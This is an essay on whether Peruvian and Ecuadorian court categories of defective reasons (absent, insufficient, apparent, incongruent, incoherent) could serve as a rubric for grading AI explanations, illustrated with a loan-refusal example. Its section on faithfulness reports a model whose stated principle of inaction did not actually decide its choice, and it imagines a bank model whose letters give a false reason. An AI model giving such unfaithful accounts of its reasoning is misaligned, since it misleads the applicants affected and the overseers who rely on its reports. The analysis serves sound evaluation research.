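# Legal Categories of Defective Reasons as a Rubric for AI Explanations

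## Reasons, explanations and what makes them defective

A statement of reasons is the text in which an authority justifies its decision. Courts in several countries annul decisions because this statement is defective, whatever they think of the outcome. Some have categorized the defects, as Peru's constitutional court did under six headings in 2008. The reasons may be missing, insufficient or contradictory, or they may leave the relevant question unanswered. They may also be merely apparent, which means they have the form of a justification but contain nothing that supports the decision. AI models now also produce justifications in large numbers.

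Suppose a bank uses an AI model to decide on loan applications, and the model turns one down. The bank might tell the applicant, "We refused your application because it did not meet our criteria for approval." Or it might tell her, "We refused your application because your existing debt payments take up 52 percent of your monthly income, and our limit for a loan of this size is 40 percent." Both explanations contain a "because" and match the decision, but the first only restates the refusal. The second tells the applicant something she did not know. She can check the 52 percent against her bank statements, ask whether the bank counted a debt she has already repaid, or pay off some debt and apply again.

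A judge who found the bare sentence in an official decision would have a name for what is wrong with it. Such names might serve as a rubric, a written set of criteria with rules for applying them, that people could use to grade the explanations AI models give. This is a hypothesis. The courts made their categories for human officials who owe the public a justification, and the categories may not carry over to software.

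### Why the law requires reasons

In *Canada c. Vavilov* (2019), a ruling on how judges should review the decisions of administrative bodies, the Supreme Court of Canada gave a fairly full list of the purposes of reasons. Reasons show the people affected that the decision-maker considered their arguments. They guard against arbitrary uses of public power and the appearance of arbitrariness. They let a reviewing court see the rationale it has to review. The court added that officials who must draft reasons examine their own thinking more carefully.

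European Union law has much the same list. Mendes's chapter on the EU duty to give reasons identifies three functions: telling citizens and member states how the institutions use their powers, supporting judicial review, and making decision-makers regulate themselves. Union Syndicale's *Staff Matters 36* (2026) summarises a recent Court of Justice ruling in a staff dispute over a refused reclassification. According to that summary, the reasoning must be clear and unequivocal, so that the people affected know the grounds and the court can exercise its review. How much reasoning is required depends on the content of the act, the kind of grounds and the interest those people have in an explanation.

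The purpose that matters most to the loan applicant is contesting the decision. An appeal has to challenge a specific ground, and someone who does not know the ground can only repeat that she disagrees. Giving reasons also has a moral purpose, which *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes as respect for human autonomy and rationality. The same paper proposes legal reason-giving as a possible blueprint for overseeing AI systems, but warns that current methods of explaining those systems are often unreliable. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on EU bodies that rely on AI to inform their decisions, concludes that the duty to give reasons is a useful starting point there but leaves several matters unclear.

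Some purposes of giving reasons apply to AI better than others. Writing reasons can discipline an official only if the official writes them before the decision is final. An explanation that a separate method computes after the decision may help the applicant and the court, but it comes too late to improve the decision.

The law does not require reasons for every decision. In Canada, written reasons tend to be required where the parties had a right to take part, where the decision weighs heavily on someone, or where there is a right of appeal. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) identifies three conditions under which society more broadly expects an explanation: the decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, there is value in knowing whether it was mistaken, and there is some reason to suspect a mistake. The paper points out that explanations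 take time, and that a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague would see fewer patients. A missing explanation is therefore a defect only where somebody owed one, so a rubric for AI has to settle when explanations are owed before anyone starts grading.

### Correct and sufficient reasons

Most of the legal categories depend on a distinction between correct and sufficient justification, which Ecuador's constitutional court drew in *Sentencia No. 1158-17-EP/21* (Corte Constitucional del Ecuador, 2021). A correct justification is the best possible argument in law and on the facts, and every authority should aim for it. The constitutional right to a statement of reasons guarantees only a sufficient justification, which contains enough for the person to defend herself. Under Ecuador's constitution, a decision lacks reasons if it fails to state the legal rules or principles behind it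 or to explain why they apply to the facts. A decision that meets this minimum can still be mistaken. People can challenge the mistake through other remedies, such as an appeal, and the right to reasons exists partly so that they can do so.

The loan letter shows why the two standards come in this order. Suppose the bank's real limit is 60 percent and the letter misstates it. The explanation with figures is then incorrect, but because it is sufficient, the applicant can prove it wrong. The bare refusal contains nothing she could disprove.

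Other courts make the same distinction. In a 1987 passage quoted in the Ecuadorian judgment, Spain's Constitutional Court held that checking the legal correctness of every judgment would turn the court itself into another court of appeal. The EU's General Court repeated the point in 2019 in two cases about rejected bids for a public contract. *Rejection of a tenderer's bid* (Goudie, 2019) reports the court's view that the duty to state reasons is distinct from whether the grounds are correct, and that the bidder must be able to understand how the comments on the bid led to its marks. Ecuador's court was still using the standard in February 2025, when it upheld an appeal judgment in *Sentencia 1852-21-EP/25* (2025) because the judgment's legal and factual grounds were sufficient.

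Canadian courts apply a stricter standard. The Supreme Court of Canada also tells judges not to look for the "correct" answer, but it requires an internally coherent chain of analysis that is defensible on the facts and the law. A decision fails review if the decision-maker did not justify it, even if the outcome could have been justified.

An AI model can give a wrong answer and explain it in a way that has none of the legal defects, so a rubric made from these categories cannot replace a check on accuracy. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) accept the same limit in *REV*. Their score can be high for an explanation of a wrong answer if the explanation supports the answer and adds information, and they recommend using it alongside accuracy.

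### Kinds of model explanation

Doshi-Velez and colleagues say an explanation of a decision should let an observer tell how far a particular input influenced the output, so a general description of how the system works is not enough. The explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. The bare loan refusal answers none of these.

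A model explanation is any account of why an AI model gave an output, and it can take several forms. A rationale is an explanation in ordinary sentences that accompanies the answer, like both versions of the bank's letter. Step-by-step reasoning, also known as chain of thought, is the text in which a language model works towards its answer. Because the model writes both, researchers often group them as self-explanations.

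Feature attributions are scores for how much each input mattered, usually computed by a separate method. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, gives the example of a credit refusal in which the applicant's age of 55 contributed 40 percent towards the rejection. One popular method, LIME, gets such scores by building a simpler model that imitates the complicated one near a single case. A related form, the counterfactual explanation, states what would have reversed the result, such as that the applicant would have got the loan at 50 or younger.

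Legal categories fit some of these forms better than others, because courts developed the categories for argument in prose. A rationale can contain a contradiction or leave a question unanswered, but most of the defects do not apply to a list of percentages, which has no premises or conclusion. Górski reports that lawyers who saw passages of text with the influential fragments marked were unsure how to interpret them, because lawyers work with facts, evidence and chains of argument.

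He concludes from this that the consumer needs a justification, which offers reasons for an output, rather than an explanation in the technical sense, which traces how the output arose. The justification should set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and connect them in an argument she can challenge. Judges are likewise expected to give reasons for their decisions without describing the activity of their neurons. The analogy is good up to a point, but a justification that isn't tied to the process behind the decision may give grounds other than those the model acted on. An applicant who challenges that justification would leave the actual grounds unchallenged.

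### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

Researchers distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how far it reflects what actually produced the model's output, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) describes a plausible explanation as one that "merely sounds reasonable to humans".

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) presented the language model GPT-5.2 with a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, and explained that with equal numbers on each side it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, the model chose to swerve, killing the four men. Plenty of people would accept the principle of inaction as a reason, but it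 cannot have been what decided the first case.

A judge who read only the explanation would find a rule, an application of the rule to the facts and a conclusion that follows. This fault appears only when someone runs a second case. Human decision-makers are not a safe standard of comparison, because people are notoriously inaccurate about their own reasons after the event, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues note, citing psychological research from the 1970s.

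A model may also reason badly, reach a wrong answer and report its reasoning accurately. Its explanation is then faithful but unpersuasive, which is more useful to an auditor than one that is persuasive but unfaithful.

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's output. Mayne and colleagues measured it by giving a second AI model, the predictor, a question, the first model's answer and a slightly different question, and asking what the first model would answer to that. The predictor guessed once without the explanation and once with it. The difference in accuracy is the simulatability gain. Because a predictor that is already right most of the time has little room to improve, the researchers divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

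normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 percent, the normalized gain is 10 points out of a possible 30, or one third. A score of 1 would mean perfect prediction, 0 would mean the explanations didn't help, and a negative score would mean they misled. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions on health, business and ethics, the normalized gain ranged from 11 to 37 percent, so the explanations helped predict how the models would behave. But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong guess, including the one for the car dilemma.

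Mayne and colleagues treat the gain as a measure of faithfulness, but it is better to distinguish the two, because an unfaithful explanation can still help a reader predict decisions. Suppose the bank's model refuses people by postcode, while the bank's letters give low income as the reason. If poor applicants cluster in certain postcodes, a reader who trusts the letters will predict many refusals correctly but be wrong about their cause.

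### What a rubric has to do

Two graders using the legal categories could classify the bare loan refusal differently. One might mark it as insufficient because she thinks failing the criteria is a reason, though a thin one. The other might mark it as merely apparent because he thinks it contains no reason at all. If the written definitions can't settle which grader is right, the rubric has two names for one thing. Unless its categories are distinct, the counts of each defect mean little.

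Different graders also have to apply it the same way. The usual measure is inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent graders give the same text the same label, corrected for chance. The correction matters because two graders who each label a random 90 percent of explanations as sufficient will agree 82 percent of the time without reading any of them.

Some disagreement comes from the graders rather than the definitions. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, observe that a lay reader may find a medical explanation convincing because of its technical vocabulary, while a doctor sees that its reasoning is flawed. They add that in subjective tasks such as judging hate speech, people with different backgrounds give different but equally valid explanations. A rubric therefore has to specify what its graders should know, and it should not count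 every disagreement between them as an error.

The hardest requirement is validity, which means that the rubric must measure what it claims to measure. An earlier test that Ecuador's constitutional court used from 2012 failed this requirement. It was meant to establish whether a decision had adequate reasons, but one of its parameters was in substance whether the judge had applied the law correctly, so any legal error could count as a failure to give reasons. Chen and colleagues found a similar problem in computer science, where two existing metrics gave high scores to vacuous rationales, which only combine the question and the answer in a sentence.

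A common test of faithfulness deletes the words that an explanation cites and checks whether the output changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a language model may answer from what it learned in training, regardless of the input, and that small changes in spacing or punctuation can also alter its output. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* calls faithfulness an open validation problem because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly and the available proxies may capture different things.

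High agreement between graders does not establish validity. Graders who picked whichever of the bank's two letters was longer would agree almost every time. If the bank padded its bare refusal with a few paragraphs about responsible lending, they would still agree with one another but would choose the wrong letter.

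## Peru, 2008: six headings for faulty reasons

Peru's Constitutional Tribunal set out six headings for faulty reasons in *EXP. N.° 00728-2008-PHC/TC* (2008), its 13 October ruling on a habeas corpus claim by Giuliana Llamoja. Llamoja and her mother had fought with kitchen knives at home in March 2005. The light went out during the struggle, and the mother died of a cut to the left carotid artery. A Lima court convicted Llamoja of parricide in 2006. In January 2007 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction and reduced the sentence to 12 years, though two of its judges would have acquitted her. Llamoja then brought the habeas corpus claim, which in Peru can be used to challenge a final judgment that manifestly violates someone's liberty and right to a fair process.

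### The Llamoja case

Llamoja said that she had acted in self-defence and that the courts had counted the wounds selectively. Her mother had 60, but 56 of them broke only the outer skin and did not bleed, and one was fatal. Llamoja had about 22, of which the judges considered four. She argued that if they ignored her slighter wounds, they should also ignore her mother's 56, which would leave four each. She added that nobody had established whose hand made the fatal cut.

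The Supreme Court had relied heavily on the number of cuts. The daughter had four small ones and the mother had more than 60, which the court took as a sign that the daughter was attacking rather than defending herself. The court cited the rules of logic and experience and inferred from this and the other circumstances that the daughter meant to kill.

The Tribunal objected that the number of wounds does not show who attacked whom. An attacker can leave a fight with more wounds than the victim, who may have only one. The Tribunal also found the Supreme Court's story incoherent. The Court said at one point that the mother attacked with a knife and cut her daughter's palm, but later that she favoured less dangerous means, such as a blunt object or her fists, while the daughter relied on a blade. This criticism is rather severe, because both statements are true if the mother used the knife once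 and then mostly punched.

A more serious fault was that the Supreme Court never explained why it believed Llamoja had made the fatal cut. It established the death and then stated that she had caused it. Because it relied on circumstantial evidence, it should have identified the facts it took as proved, the fact it inferred from them and the rule that connected the two. It appealed to logic and experience without naming any particular rule. One member of the Tribunal, Ernesto Álvarez Miranda, agreed with the outcome but thought circumstantial evidence was a matter for the criminal courts.

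Llamoja won only in part. The Tribunal annulled the Supreme Court's decision and ordered that court to issue a new one, but it left the 2006 conviction and the detention order in force and refused to release her. It explained that it objected to the reasoning in the text of the decision, not to missing or weak evidence, so the Supreme Court could convict her again if it could justify doing so.

### The list in paragraph 7

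Paragraph 7 of the ruling says that the right to reasons covers these situations, among others:

1. Absent or merely apparent reasons. The decision has no reasons, or the reasons do not give the minimum grounds for it, do not respond to the parties' allegations, or only go through the motions with phrases that have no basis in fact or law.
2. Faulty internal reasoning. The conclusion does not follow from the judge's own premises, or the account is so confused that it cannot convey the reasons coherently.
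3. Unjustified premises. The judge has not examined whether the premises hold in fact or in law.
4. Insufficient reasons. The text lacks the minimum of factual or legal reasons that the decision needs. The judge does not have to answer every claim, and the shortage matters constitutionally only if it is manifest in light of what the judge is deciding.
5. Substantially incongruent reasons. The judge alters the dispute that the parties brought (active incongruence), or leaves claims unanswered or steers the decision away from the dispute, so that a party cannot defend itself (incongruence by omission).
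6. Decisions that need special justification. The judge dismisses a claim or restricts a fundamental right such as liberty, and so owes fuller reasons than usual.

The Tribunal's findings against the Supreme Court fall under only two of these headings, faulty internal reasoning and unjustified premises. The Tribunal defined the other four but did not apply them in the case.

Two judges of the Tribunal Constitucional had drafted the list earlier, in a dissent to *EXP. N.° 1744-2005-PA/TC* (2005). They warned against treating it as closed, since judicial practice is always more varied than any list. The Tribunal first adopted it in December 2006, without the heading on special justification, in *EXP. 3943-2006-PA/TC* (2006). The applicant there complained that the Supreme Court had rejected his appeal on the ground he had raised and also on two he had not. The Tribunal called this an "excess"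 of reasons and found no violation. Superfluous reasons are therefore not a defect, at least where the judge has also addressed the point the party raised.

### Internal and external justification

The headings on faulty internal reasoning and unjustified premises come from the theory of legal argument, which distinguishes internal justification (whether the conclusion follows from the premises) from external justification (whether there is good reason to accept the premises). Tannert Peña (2026), in *La teoría de la argumentación jurídica en el Tribunal Constitucional del Perú*, traces the Peruvian headings to two philosophers of law who work with this distinction, Robert Alexy and Manuel Atienza.

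In Alexy's example, soldiers must tell the truth in matters of service, Mr M is a soldier, and so Mr M must tell the truth in matters of service. The conclusion follows from the premises. Tannert Peña changes the example so that a judge concludes, from much the same premises, that Mr M must be punished for contempt. That does not follow, because neither premise is about a lie or a penalty. But even the valid version depends on its premises being true, and Mr M could object that he left the army last year.

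The Tribunal illustrated unjustified premises with a case about damage. A judge establishes that damage occurred and concludes that "X" caused it, but gives no reason for connecting X with the event. The 2005 dissent includes the rest of the argument:

1. Damage has occurred.
2. X caused it.
3. Under the Civil Code, whoever causes damage must pay compensation.
4. Therefore X must pay compensation.

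The logic is valid, but it would be just as valid if the judge replaced X with Y, and then Y would have to pay. Nothing in the text favours one over the other, because the judge has asserted the second step, that X caused the damage, without supporting it. The support would have to be evidence, such as a witness who saw X break the window. Atienza describes this part of the work as a kind of induction from testimony and expert reports, and deductive logic cannot replace it. The Supreme Court's statement that Llamoja made the fatal cut was unsupported in the same way.

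The same thing could happen in the bank's letter to the loan applicant. Suppose the bank wrote that it refuses high-risk applicants and that she is one. The refusal follows from those premises, but the bank gives no reason for classing her as high-risk, and the letter would read the same for anyone else it refused. A grader who checked only whether the conclusion followed would pass the letter.

It can be hard to tell a bad inference from a bad premise. The Tribunal classed the argument from the number of wounds as an invalid inference. Yet it also attributed to the Supreme Court the premise that in a knife fight the person with fewer wounds must be the attacker. If that premise is included, the conclusion follows, and the fault is that the premise is false. Almost any invalid argument can be made valid by adding a premise in this way. Two careful graders could therefore put the same sentence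 under different headings, depending on whether they supply the missing premise, and they would need a rule about when to supply it.

The Tribunal's own model of good circumstantial reasoning has a related difficulty. A witness sees B hurry out of C's house, frightened and holding a bloody knife, shortly before C is found stabbed to death. The maxim in the example is that someone who leaves a house in that state has killed a person, so the judge concludes that B killed C. But B might have discovered the body and picked up the knife. The Tribunal had rejected the count of wounds because it allowed more than one conclusion, and the witness's account does too. The model's advantage is that the judge states the maxim openly, so B's lawyer can attack it.

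### Where the headings overlap

Peruvian courts still use the list. In *Expediente 01403-2024-PHC/TC* (2024), the Tribunal Constitucional wrote that it does not in principle decide whether a convicted person committed the crime, but that it will rule on the merits if the reasons have a defect under paragraph 7. The court has little need to distinguish between the defects, since any of them can lead to annulment, but a rubric needs distinct categories.

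Two of the headings overlap most clearly when a judge does not answer the parties. Failing to respond to their allegations is one form of merely apparent reasons, and leaving their claims unanswered is incongruence by omission. The Supreme Court applies the duty of congruence to arguments as well as claims, so distinguishing allegations (a party's arguments) from claims (what the party wants the court to order) does not reliably separate the two headings.

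How serious a defect must be to count also depends on its heading. Insufficiency must be manifest, and the Tribunal says that not every degree of incongruence is open to review, but its definition of apparent reasons has no such threshold. Under the insufficiency heading, judges do not have to answer every claim. This is consistent with the incongruence heading only if some claims are important enough to require an answer and others are not, and the list includes no test for telling them apart.

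Separating insufficient reasons from apparent ones poses another difficulty. The 2005 dissent called insufficiency an ambiguous concept that judges must delimit case by case. Tannert Peña sensibly distinguishes insufficient reasons, which exist but lack depth or breadth, from apparent reasons, which are empty. But the article then gives generic reasoning as an example of both. It also treats self-contradiction as a source of apparent reasons, although the Tribunal's heading for incoherent reasoning already covers it.

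Special justification does not belong in a list of defects, because it is a stricter duty that applies when the stakes are high, rather than a fault in a text like a contradiction or an unanswered question. It would work better in a rubric as an instruction about how much to demand before calling reasons sufficient. An explanation for denying someone a mortgage would then have to contain more than an explanation for recommending a film.

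One property case shows that a single fault can fit several labels. Two people had built a wall and other structures in a stream bed at a beach resort, and a court convicted them of aggravated usurpation, which means depriving someone of possession of land by violence, threats, deceit or abuse of trust. The appeal judges declared their guilt proved because the municipality had found the construction irregular, but did not address whether the defendants had dispossessed anyone, or by what means. The Tribunal Constitucional annulled the judgment in *EXP. N.° 00469-2011-PHC/TC* (2012), quoting the definition of absent or apparent reasons. But the appeal judges had given a reason, supported by a municipal resolution and a technical report. Because that reason did not establish the crime, a grader could reasonably call the fault an invalid inference, insufficient reasons, or irrelevant reasons,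 a category that Ecuador's court later made separate.

Litigants and judges mix the labels too. The appellant in *Exp. 06289-2024-0* (2024) complained of apparent reasons, saying that the court had treated her request for an acquittal as a dispute about the admissibility of evidence. That complaint is closer to the definition of incongruence. In *Casación N° 3584-2008 Lima* (2023), the Corte Suprema de Justicia de la República put one omission under two headings when it held that an appeal court had breached the principle of congruence through insufficient reasons.

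The Supreme Court did something similar on 16 May 2024 in *Casación N.° 20887-2021 Cusco* (Corte Suprema de Justicia de la República, 2024). The police had forced a junior officer in Cusco into retirement for missing more than five consecutive days of work. She had depression and a drinking problem, and a labour court ordered her reinstatement because the disciplinary law excuses people whose illness prevents them from recognising that they are doing wrong. The Interior Ministry appealed, arguing that no medical document had prescribed rest and that she should have reported her absence and its reasons in time. The appeal judges upheld her reinstatement, mainly because of her illness.

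The Supreme Court held that they had discussed a matter the ministry had not specifically disputed and had not properly answered the one it had raised. The court called this incongruence by omission. In the same paragraph, it said the judgment also contained apparent reasons, because its response to the appeal was not reasoned and congruent. The court annulled the judgment and ordered a new one.

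However, the appeal judges had at least partly answered the ministry's argument. According to the Supreme Court's own summary, they had written that the ministry could not rely on the officer's failure to report her reasons, or on the lack of medical leave, because her illness exempted her from responsibility. A grader who noticed that passage might call the reasons insufficient instead of incongruent. Another might find no defect, on the view that if the illness excused the absence, it also excused the failure to report it.

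## Ecuador, 2021: a court drops its checklist for a list of defects

In October 2021, Ecuador's constitutional court (Corte Constitucional del Ecuador) formally abandoned the test it had created nine years earlier for judging whether a decision has adequate reasons. It replaced the test with a list of defects and rules for when each one annuls a decision. Peru's six headings lack most of those rules, so the Ecuadorian list looks like a better starting point for a rubric. But a rubric is a kind of checklist, and the court dropped its test partly because judges were using it as one.

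The ruling, judgment 1158-17-EP/21, arose from an unfair dismissal claim that Rafael García brought against a shipping agency, Agnamar, in 2013. Appeal judges awarded him $24,270.66, and in 2017 Ecuador's National Court of Justice let the award stand. Two of the company's representatives then complained to the constitutional court that the National Court's reasons failed all three parts of the test.

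### The test of 2012

Judges who applied the test checked whether a decision was reasonable, logical and comprehensible. A decision was reasonable if it was based on the constitution and the law and used them correctly. It was logical if the conclusion was coherent with the premises and the final ruling was coherent with the conclusion. It was comprehensible if its language was clear enough for the public beyond the parties, which the court called the "great social audience". A decision that failed any of these checks breached the constitutional right to a statement of reasons.

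The constitutional court came to use the test routinely in extraordinary protection actions, in which a person asks it to review a final judgment for breaches of constitutional rights. From 2008 to June 2019, about half of these actions concerned the judgment's reasons, and the court decided about 91 percent of that half with the test. The court does not explain how it accounted for the four years before the test existed when calculating this figure. It stopped using the test in February 2019.

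The court's first objection was that the test required reasons to be correct, not just sufficient. The reasonableness requirement was mainly responsible, but the logic and comprehensibility requirements had developed the same problem. In a 2015 ruling, the court had found that a judgment lacked logic because its premises conflicted with the legislation in force, which is an objection to its law rather than its logic. And if every ordinary citizen must be able to follow a judgment, a sound tax ruling could be void just for being technical.

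Except in a few rulings, the court had also used the test to examine only a decision's legal grounds and not the evidence, so a trial judge could in principle pass without explaining why he believed one witness over another. The test did not take account of the constitution's own outline of what reasons must contain.

The court's most important objection for a rubric is that judges treated the test as an algorithm. A judge who went through the three requirements one by one could persuade the parties that his verdict was right simply because he had followed the procedure. The court said this false appearance of exactness could cover up judicial errors. Ricaurte (2023), in *Derecho a la motivación*, agrees and finds two basic mistakes in the 2012 ruling. It assumed that such parameters can work like an algorithm, and it confused correct reasons with sufficient ones.

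### Why the court refused to write another test

The court replaced the old test with guidelines rather than a new test, and left them open to later development. The closed list of three requirements had given judges the impression that nothing else could be wrong with a decision, although the court had since found faults that the list did not cover. The court also said that judges should examine the particular argument a party attacks, for the reasons the party gives, and that they have no duty to audit the whole decision.

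An appendix to the judgment adds the more philosophical argument that the quality of reasons is a matter of degree, so the boundary between sufficient and insufficient reasons is blurred. Some cases are clear, but in others a reader can see the flaw and still cannot tell whether it makes the reasons insufficient or only less good. The court concluded that no closed set of rules could settle such cases mechanically.

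Some of this objection is easier to meet, because a rubric can include a category for unforeseen faults and its designers can revise it. False exactness is harder to fix. If a grader works through a four-box checklist and reports a score of three out of four, the number looks like a measurement even if another grader would have ticked different boxes. Having several people grade the same texts would show how often this happens, but it would not help with the penumbra, where careful graders may disagree because the text is borderline.

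### Sufficient for what?

The guidelines start from the criterion that an argument is sufficient if its structure is minimally complete. It needs sufficient legal grounds, so the authority must state and justify the rules it relies on and explain why they apply. It also needs sufficient factual grounds, so the authority must justify the facts it takes as proved, normally by analysing the evidence. The factual part can be very short or missing if the parties agree on the facts or the dispute is purely about law.

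The court applies this criterion to single arguments rather than to whole decisions. It defines an argument as the reasoning that answers one legal question, such as whether an employer dismissed someone unfairly. How much compensation is due is a separate question with its own argument, and one argument can be sufficient while the other is not. An argument's length doesn't determine whether it is sufficient. The court quotes a Spanish ruling that piling up obvious arguments can be as disturbing as giving too few, because it makes the disputed points hard to find.

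How much an authority must write depends on what is at stake. A criminal conviction needs reasons that show how the evidence overcame reasonable doubt and why the defence's arguments failed, but a simple administrative act needs much less. Disciplinary sanctions fall in between, and sanctions against judges require fuller reasons than other disciplinary decisions. The standard also depends on how complex the case is and how thin reasons would affect a person's ability to defend herself. Ecuador's court mostly uses the stakes to raise or lower the standard, whereas Peru's tribunal gives them a heading in its list of defects.

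The court also told judges to read reasons charitably. A judge reviewing a decision, unlike a professor marking an essay, can annul it, with real consequences for the people involved. She should therefore presume that the reasons are sufficient and find a breach only if there are solid arguments to the contrary. In one case the court upheld a ruling even though the appeal judges had miscited a provision, because they had explained that the Labour Code governed the worker's job at a university and has no rule on nepotism.

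A text can leave some premises implicit, and a charitable reader should recover them from the context but must not add content foreign to the text. This partly settles the difficulty about missing premises in the Peruvian knife case, because a reader may supply a premise only if the context shows that the judges relied on it, though two readers can still disagree about what the context shows.

The same charity probably should not apply to AI. The court presumes that reasons are sufficient because it presumes that official acts are valid, but there is no comparable basis for a presumption in favour of a language model's output. A charitable reader may also fill a gap in a fluent explanation with a good reason of her own and then credit the model with it. But a grader who refused to fill any gaps would fail almost every explanation, since nobody writes down every premise.

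### The defects and the court's examples

The court distinguished three basic defects: reasons can be absent, insufficient or apparent. As an example of absent reasons, it cited a provincial court that copied out the claim and the speeches from the hearing, then concluded that rights had been violated without saying which rights or how.

The example of insufficient reasons concerns jurisdiction. Under the constitution, a claim for the protection of rights can go to a judge in the place where the disputed act originated or in the place where it had effects. The judges in the example gave a real reason, but they considered only where the act originated.

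Ecuador's third defect covers any argument that looks sufficient at first sight but is in fact absent or insufficient because of a fault in it. This is wider than the ordinary sense of "merely apparent reasons", which is empty phrases. The court identified four faults that can cause this defect, one of which has two forms with different consequences, and said the list is neither strict nor closed.

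| Fault | What it means | When it annuls the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Logical incoherence | One statement affirms what another denies | Only if the rest of the argument is insufficient without the contradictory statements |
| Decisional incoherence | The decision differs from the conclusion the authority has just reached | Always |
| Irrelevance | The reasons have nothing to do with the disputed point | Only if the rest of the argument is insufficient without them |
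| Incongruence | The authority ignores or distorts a party's relevant argument, or skips a question that the law requires it to address | Always |
| Incomprehensibility | A lawyer cannot reasonably understand the passage, or a lay reader cannot if the party has no lawyer | Only if the rest of the argument is insufficient without the passage |

The court's examples make both forms of incoherence easy to recognise. One panel of judges wrote that a ruling was open to a certain kind of appeal and, some lines later, that it was not. Another concluded that neither the first judge nor the panel itself had jurisdiction over the case, but confirmed his judgment anyway.

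The court's main example of irrelevance is less convincing. A provincial court annulled a trial on the ground that a party had been unable to defend itself. It supported this with quotations about the right to a defence, but never identified anything in the trial that had prevented one. This is a failure, but the quotations were about the right subject, so calling the reasons insufficient would be at least as accurate. The appendix has a clearer example, in which a judge refused a man's request for the return of a motorcycle partly by referring to an earlier order about a motorcycle with a different number plate.

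Reasons are not irrelevant just because they apply the wrong law. A judge who convicted someone under the provision on stealing livestock for taking a neighbour's dog would make a legal error, and the remedy would be an appeal on that point, but his reasons would still be about the theft. A grader would likewise have to distinguish an explanation that applies the wrong criterion to the question from one that discusses something else.

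In the court's example of incongruence by omission, an appeal court noted but never answered a ministry's argument that the first judge lacked jurisdiction. In its example of incongruence by distortion, judges discussed an article of a statute that the appellant had not invoked. Incongruence concerning legal requirements would occur if a judge refused to release a detainee without considering the whole of the detention, the current conditions and whether the detainee belongs to a vulnerable group.

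A passage can be incomprehensible without being badly written. In the court's example, a judgment quoted an article of the constitution, but readers could not tell from the judgment's layout whether the judges were making their own point or copying the speech of the state's lawyer.

### Removing the bad sentences

For three of the faults in the table, the court in effect uses a severing test. It removes the contradictory, irrelevant or unintelligible passages and asks whether the remaining text is a sufficient justification. In one case, an order rejecting an appeal by the customs service contained two sections about a different appeal, filed by a different lawyer against a judgment of another date. The court set those sections aside, found that the remaining sections justified the rejection, and left the order in force.

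Suppose the bank's letter to the loan applicant gives two grounds for refusal. Her debt payments take up 52 percent of her income, above the limit of 40 percent, and she has been in her job for less than the required two years. But the letter also states that she has had the same job for nine years. A grader would remove both statements about the job, and the letter would still pass because the ground about debt is enough by itself. If the letter gave only the ground about debt, but put her payments at 52 percent in one line and 35 percent in another, the grader would remove both figures and nothing would remain to justify the refusal.

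The grader has to remove both contradictory statements, not just the one that looks false. Otherwise she could pass almost any contradictory text by keeping the statement that supports the decision. The procedure determines which sentences she ignores, but whether the rest is sufficient still depends on the standard for that kind of decision. So at the second step she still faces the borderline cases that worried the court.

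Incongruence and decisional incoherence have no second step, because removing sentences can't supply an answer that the authority never gave or connect a conclusion to a decision that contradicts it. Under incongruence, only relevant arguments require an answer. An argument is relevant if it significantly affects how the authority should resolve the legal question, and especially if it points to the opposite result.

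Peru's list lacked this test. If the applicant had argued that the bank counted a debt she had already repaid, and that her payments were below 40 percent, the bank would have to respond. It could ignore a remark that she had been a loyal customer for twenty years, unless loyalty affected its decisions. Ecuador's court counts an unanswered argument as a defect in the reasons, but it treats a judge's failure to rule on a party's request as a breach of a different right.

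### How the Agnamar case ended

The company's representatives lost on every point, by nine votes to none. Two of their six complaints were, in substance, that the National Court had misapplied the law, and the court held that this had nothing to do with whether the reasons were sufficient. The court blamed the old test for the confusion.

The company's charge of contradiction failed because it had quoted only part of a sentence, and the court read the whole. The clerk's record of a hearing had named someone who was not a party and mentioned evidence that nobody had requested earlier, and the company argued that these errors made the trial void. The National Court acknowledged that a violation of procedure can annul a trial. According to the company, the National Court then wrote that the law does not treat a violation of procedure as a ground for annulment. The full sentence was about "an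 error of this nature", meaning a slip in the written record, and the audio recording showed that the judge had handled the evidence properly.

The company also complained that the National Court had discussed the wrong articles of law and failed to address one that the company had invoked. That article obliges judges to act when they find a ground for annulling a trial. The National Court had found no such ground, so the article did not apply, and the constitutional court accepted this as an implicit answer. A stricter reader might have called the omission incongruence.

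The company had filed this complaint under "logic", although it had nothing to do with logic. The court noted that a plausible complaint of this kind fitted none of the three old requirements. An allegation that the National Court had merely copied the appeal judges' reasoning also fitted none of them, and it turned out to be untrue. The last complaint, about comprehensibility, only repeated the others. The court observed that even if the earlier complaints had been right, the judgment would have had to be comprehensible enough for someone to verify them.

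### What changed in 2025

The Corte Constitucional del Ecuador clarified the categories in February 2025, in judgment 1852-21-EP/25. Luci Paladines, who cared for a son with a severe disability, had lost a provisional post under the education ministry. She complained that the appeal judges had ignored her main argument, that carers like her have special job protection. The court found that the judges had answered it by reasoning that this protection is not absolute and that her appointment was always going to end once someone won the competition for the permanent post.

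The appeal judges had also checked the ministry's dismissal notice and found it reasonable, logical and easy to understand. They were still using this test in March 2021, two years after the constitutional court had stopped using it and seven months before that court formally abandoned it.

The court explained that an authority can breach the right to reasons in only two ways, absence and insufficiency. Appearance is not a third way, as the court had already said in a 2024 ruling. The four faults are indicators that reasons may be absent or insufficient. When the decision contradicts the conclusion, reasons are absent because the parties cannot know why the authority decided as it did. When the authority ignores a relevant argument, the reasons are insufficient. The other faults make reasons either absent or insufficient, depending on whether they affect the whole argument or part of it.

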